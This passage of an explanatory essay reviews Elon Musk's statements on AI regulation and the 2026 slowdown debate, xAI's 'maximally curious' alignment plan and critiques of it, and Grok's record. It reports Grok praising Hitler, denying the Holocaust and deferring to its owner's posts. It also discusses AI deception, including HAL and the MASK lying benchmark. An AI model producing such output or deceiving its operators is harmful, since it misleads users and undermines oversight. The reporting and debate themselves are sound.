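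The bill would very likely have applied to xAI, and OpenAI opposed it. This is the best evidence that Musk's support for regulation was sincere, although a rule that binds every large developer also slows a newcomer's rivals. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### Slowing down in 2026

The idea of a pause returned in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support a slower pace for automated AI development. They acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the problem in the table above.

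On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and called on other companies to do the same. Altman agreed and promised similar oversight. Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right", according to the AFP report *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* in Gulf News.

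The commentator Grech (2026) argued in the blog post *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing with these three words. That seems fair, since Musk's reply contained no commitment that anyone could check, whereas Altman had at least named something his company would do. President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days, and as of 17 September Grech had not seen Altman or Musk defend it since. Less than three weeks before endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk had been explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, according to Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

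On 18 September, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name after SpaceX absorbed it). They alleged that the leaders' public agreement on 12 September was an illegal deal between competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules.

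"Dario is right" is weak evidence of a deal, because agreeing with an essay is different from promising a competitor to hold back. But the suit shows a real obstacle to slowing down. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption. Musk's idea of a referee is more useful than his idea of a pause, because a law that binds all the companies would avoid both problems.

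The White House offered a milder measure, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. Musk attended a meeting there for SpaceX on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and all six companies signed. Trump also wanted people to call AI "Super Intelligence", and within days Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. In Paris, Musk had used a term close to "Super Intelligence" for what he feared.

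Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for both internal and outside audits, but an auditor can't order a company to stop. Musk had asked in 2023 for a regulator to act as referee. The accord has no regulator, although the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

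## What did Musk say about his own AI company, and what did it become?

Musk already owned an AI company when he called for a referee in Paris, but the available reports of the talk contain nothing about it. Mollman and Kahn covered his remarks on AI without mentioning the company, EM360Tech quotes nothing about it, and Video Highlight's summary lists no segment on it. That summary is incomplete, so he may have discussed the company without these reports recording it.

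Musk did talk about the outlook behind xAI. According to Video Highlight's summary, he told Lévy that he had learned from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel, that knowing what to ask about the universe matters more than finding answers. Four weeks later, the company announced that its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

### What the public knew by June 2023

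Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared. State records listed him as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). In April the *Financial Times* reported that he had acquired thousands of processors from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and that he was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX to help fund an AI start-up. Metz and McBride (2023) recounted both reports in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*.

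In an interview broadcast by Fox News on 17 April, Musk told Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He also said that an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it.

A month before the Paris talk, David Faber of the American business channel CNBC asked Musk how X.AI would differ from OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. Musk said it wasn't the time to discuss it and promised a launch event, according to CNBC's transcript (2023). If he was silent about the company in Paris, that was consistent with his answer in May. Lévy could have asked about the plan, which had been in the news for two months, but a speaker who recommends rules for an industry he is about to enter ought to mention his plans.

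### Did he want a pause so that he could catch up?

Reid Hoffman told Metz and McBride in July that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who called for a six-month pause while speeding up their own work. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, had an interest in the matter because he had also co-founded Inflection AI, which competed with both OpenAI and xAI, but his criticism doesn't depend on that interest.

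The letter's terms strengthen Hoffman's charge. The pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and X.AI had no system at all. Musk would have gained from the pause without breaking it, because X.AI could have hired staff, installed its processors and trained models up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused work on more powerful ones.

However, Musk did not expect a pause. He told CNBC that his friend, the physicist Max Tegmark, had wanted him to sign the letter, and said, "I knew it would be futile." Signing would have made little sense as a way to hold back competitors if he expected them to ignore the letter. But his signature is also weaker evidence that he was sincere, because he gave up nothing by signing a letter he expected to fail. He may well have been both worried about AI and pleased at the thought of a delay.

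Musk gave his own explanation on the evening of the launch, 12 July, in an online discussion with two members of the US Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* quotes him as saying that he would pause digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". In a second discussion, on 14 July, he said that AGI was going to happen and that he could be either a spectator, with little influence on the outcome, or a participant. Readwise has a machine-made transcript of that discussion, with many misheard words.

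This position is consistent, because a laboratory that would welcome a general pause can still lose by stopping alone. But every laboratory can make the same argument, and each new one adds another party that would have to agree to a pause.

Musk had also tried this remedy before, with OpenAI. He said on 14 July that he used to argue about AI safety with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, employed about three-quarters of the world's AI talent. He helped to found OpenAI as an open-source, non-profit counterweight to Google, and told CNBC he had given it something like $50 million. In his view OpenAI then became closed, focused on profit and dependent on Microsoft, and by 2023 he wanted a counterweight to it as well.

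Musk saw the irony and said he hoped xAI would not turn out "even worse". The only safeguard he described was that xAI, unlike Alphabet and Microsoft, was not publicly traded and so was free of stock-market pressure. This is the weakest part of his defence, because OpenAI wasn't publicly traded either, and the history he told gives reason to doubt that a founder's good intentions will survive the cost of training large models.

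Kyle Kosic, one of his engineers, who had come from OpenAI, made a better case for the company. He said that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Another competitor would reduce that danger, but it would increase the danger that companies will race ahead and neglect safety. Musk's warning in Paris of a catastrophe from carelessness is closer to the danger of neglecting safety than to the one Kosic described.

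### The launch

xAI's website named a team of 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Among them was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, co-author of a 2014 paper on "Adam", a method for training neural networks that developers use very widely. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk from AI, advised the company. His role is some evidence that Musk took the subject seriously, though an adviser can't stop a release.

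In the discussion on 14 July, Musk guessed that AGI would arrive around 2029 and said that a delay of six to twelve months would probably be worthwhile if it made AGI safe. He also said that a regulator should start with "insight", learning about the technology before proposing rules. This makes it more likely that Video Highlight's software transcribed his Paris remarks correctly when it recorded him asking for "regulatory insight" into language models. He probably meant the first stage of regulation, not a substitute for it.

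On 12 July, Musk suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning before they moved on to oversight. In the same conversation, he predicted superintelligence within five or six years. On that timetable, the rules might arrive only shortly before superintelligence did.

Musk also said that nothing deserved the name AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, and he asked where the solution was to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He called solving such a question "one key threshold", so doing it would not by itself have made a system AGI in his eyes.

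### Why would a curious AI spare humanity?

In Paris, Musk had warned of superintelligence without saying how to make it safe. At the launch, he proposed doing so by making AI "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking."

Musk argued that if developers gave an AI the aim of understanding the universe, it would prefer interesting things to dull ones because it could learn more from them. He considered humanity very interesting, and said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less so. Although he is a great fan of Mars, he said it was much less interesting than an Earth with people on it. A superintelligence with that aim would therefore want to keep humanity in existence.

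He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, for two reasons. Someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and a system that contains a precise description of good conduct also contains its inverse, a description of bad conduct. AI researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's video games. Musk argued that nobody can invert the truth in this way, since there is no such thing as "not physics".

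His other example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to a monolith without telling them about it, and concludes that it should deliver them dead. Musk drew the lesson that people should not force an AI to lie.

The HAL example shows that the argument confuses seeking the truth with telling it. HAL's fault is in what it tells the crew, while the claim that an AI would find humans interesting is about the AI's curiosity. An extremely curious system could still deceive people whenever that helped its research. Honesty towards people is more useful for safety than curiosity, because operators can ask an honest system what it is doing.

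Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI among other subjects, replied on 17 July 2023 in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* on Astral Codex Ten. He liked the spirit of the plan but thought it would be bad if it worked. He wrote that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

Being interesting doesn't entitle people to freedom or welfare. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might learn all it wanted about contented people and move on, as scientists who built colonies of happy rats went back to harsher experiments. Or it might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and study simulations that take few resources to run. Musk's premises allow all of these outcomes. Even his conclusion that humanity would survive fails if a simulation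 is interesting enough.

Alexander's second objection was that nobody knew how to make a maximally curious AI. Developers shape a system's behaviour by rewarding some actions and penalising others, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system rewarded for exploring jungles and sending probes to distant moons might learn to love discovery, or it might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could get most easily by emptying the solar system. As Alexander said, this difficulty applies to any goal, but it removes the advantage that Musk claimed for curiosity over morality.

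He was also unconvinced by the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and in his experience it never flipped into a Nazi. He added that if such flips did happen, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer dull moon dust to cities. He based the first point only on his own experience with one chatbot, but the second doesn't depend on experimental evidence.

*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on an AI safety forum, reached a similar conclusion and called the idea a "semantic stopsign", a phrase that ends questions without answering them.

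Musk could reply that he never offered curiosity as a complete plan. Alexander quotes him as calling it "the best thing I can come up with", and he was also asking for regulation. An AI with some reason to keep people around is also arguably better than one with none. Alexander proposed making AI systems follow orders first and debating larger goals later, since an owner can tell an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop. That keeps mistakes reversible, but it leaves the owner with the power, and Musk's genie story shows how following orders can go wrong.

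### Back at VivaTech, May 2024

xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. When Musk returned to the fair by video link on 23 May 2024, he talked freely about his company this time. *Life on Mars, ‘honest’ AI, and a job-free future* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as saying that developers should train AI "to be truthful and not to be politically correct". He argued that political correctness was often untrue, so training AI to be politically correct amounted to programming it to lie. He directed this criticism at OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

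Musk promised that Grok would aim for rigour and truth. He said it would also aim to be funnier than its rivals, because people who are going to die "might as well die laughing". He admitted that it had "a lot of catching up" to do but thought it could compete with OpenAI and Gemini by the end of the year.

He also compared making an AI smarter to raising a child and said that the values it grew up with mattered. A year earlier, he had recommended curiosity because it avoided the question of whose values to use. The comparison raises that question again, and when he complained about "Microsoft values", he was objecting to other people's answers to it.

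Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*, reports another suggestion from the same session. Musk said that the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is always trying to please the limbic system, the seat of instinct and feeling. He suggested that AI might serve people in the same way, and that people would give it a purpose. Unlike curiosity, this idea at least concerns human wants. But the cortex and the limbic system belong to one body and die together, and Musk gave no reason why an AI should be tied to people so closely.

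He put the chance of a "benign scenario" at about 80 per cent, according to Pringle. He had not given VivaTech a figure in 2023. He also repeated his reason for competing. *Elon Musk and the Race for Digital Superintelligence*, an article on the fan site Tesla Mag, reports him saying that the race would happen whether he liked it or not, and that he could either take part or watch others and worry.

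### How honest was Grok?

In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company deleted the posts and removed the line. It later blamed a software change that had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. The episode counts against Musk's theory, because instructing a language model to ignore politeness does not make it better at telling what is true.

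That same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI changed the instructions again. A system built to seek the truth has no good reason to start with its owner's opinions, and Musk had seen this danger in other companies' chatbots.

In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework that set out which dangers it would test for and what results it would accept. One of the tests was MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to say things it does not believe. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases. The test is meant to be hard, so this limit doesn't imply that Grok lies half the time in ordinary use. But it is still lenient for a company whose founder had told VivaTech that honesty was the best policy.

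The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the framework "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*, under the heading "Safety Third at xAI". The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Musk had signed, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and gave xAI a D. The highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. Both judgements are more than a year old and concern earlier models.

Paris prosecutors, who were already investigating X, widened their inquiry in November 2025 to include posts in French in which Grok had denied the Holocaust. In January 2026, after users had got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and the prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino for interviews in April.

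These cases also undo the distinction Musk drew on stage in 2023, when he wanted a regulator for AI but not for Twitter. Once he put his chatbot on his social network, the law for platforms applied to his AI too.

### "Kind of a failure"

At its launch, xAI said it was separate from X Corp., the owner of Twitter. In July 2023 Musk suggested that any verified human who wanted a vote on xAI's future should have one, perhaps for a $10 fee. The owners held no such vote before xAI bought X in March 2025 or before SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026.

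At VivaTech in June 2026, Yann LeCun called xAI "kind of a failure". LeCun is a competitor who regards language models as a dead end, so he was unlikely to judge xAI favorably, but some evidence supported him. By February 2026 about half of the founding team had left, including Ba, and Kosic had returned to OpenAI, one of the companies he had hoped to compete with.

xAI did catch up for a while, though later than Musk had hoped. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored about 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, which was more than any other public model had managed at the time.

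The company has also released several models since LeCun spoke. On 28 June 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla were testing Grok 4.5 and said early evaluations put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, perhaps ahead of it. Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) adds that the underlying model had 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about three times as many as the model then running Grok on X. Musk also promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year.

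The public release of Grok 4.5 followed in July. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that it was the company's first model trained with Cursor, the maker of a coding assistant. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports another flagship release in August.

Musk based his comparison with Opus on his own company's tests, and frequent releases are better evidence of effort than of quality. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Musk's company went from nothing to the top of one difficult test in two years, so "failure" is too harsh a word, but it has since lost that place.
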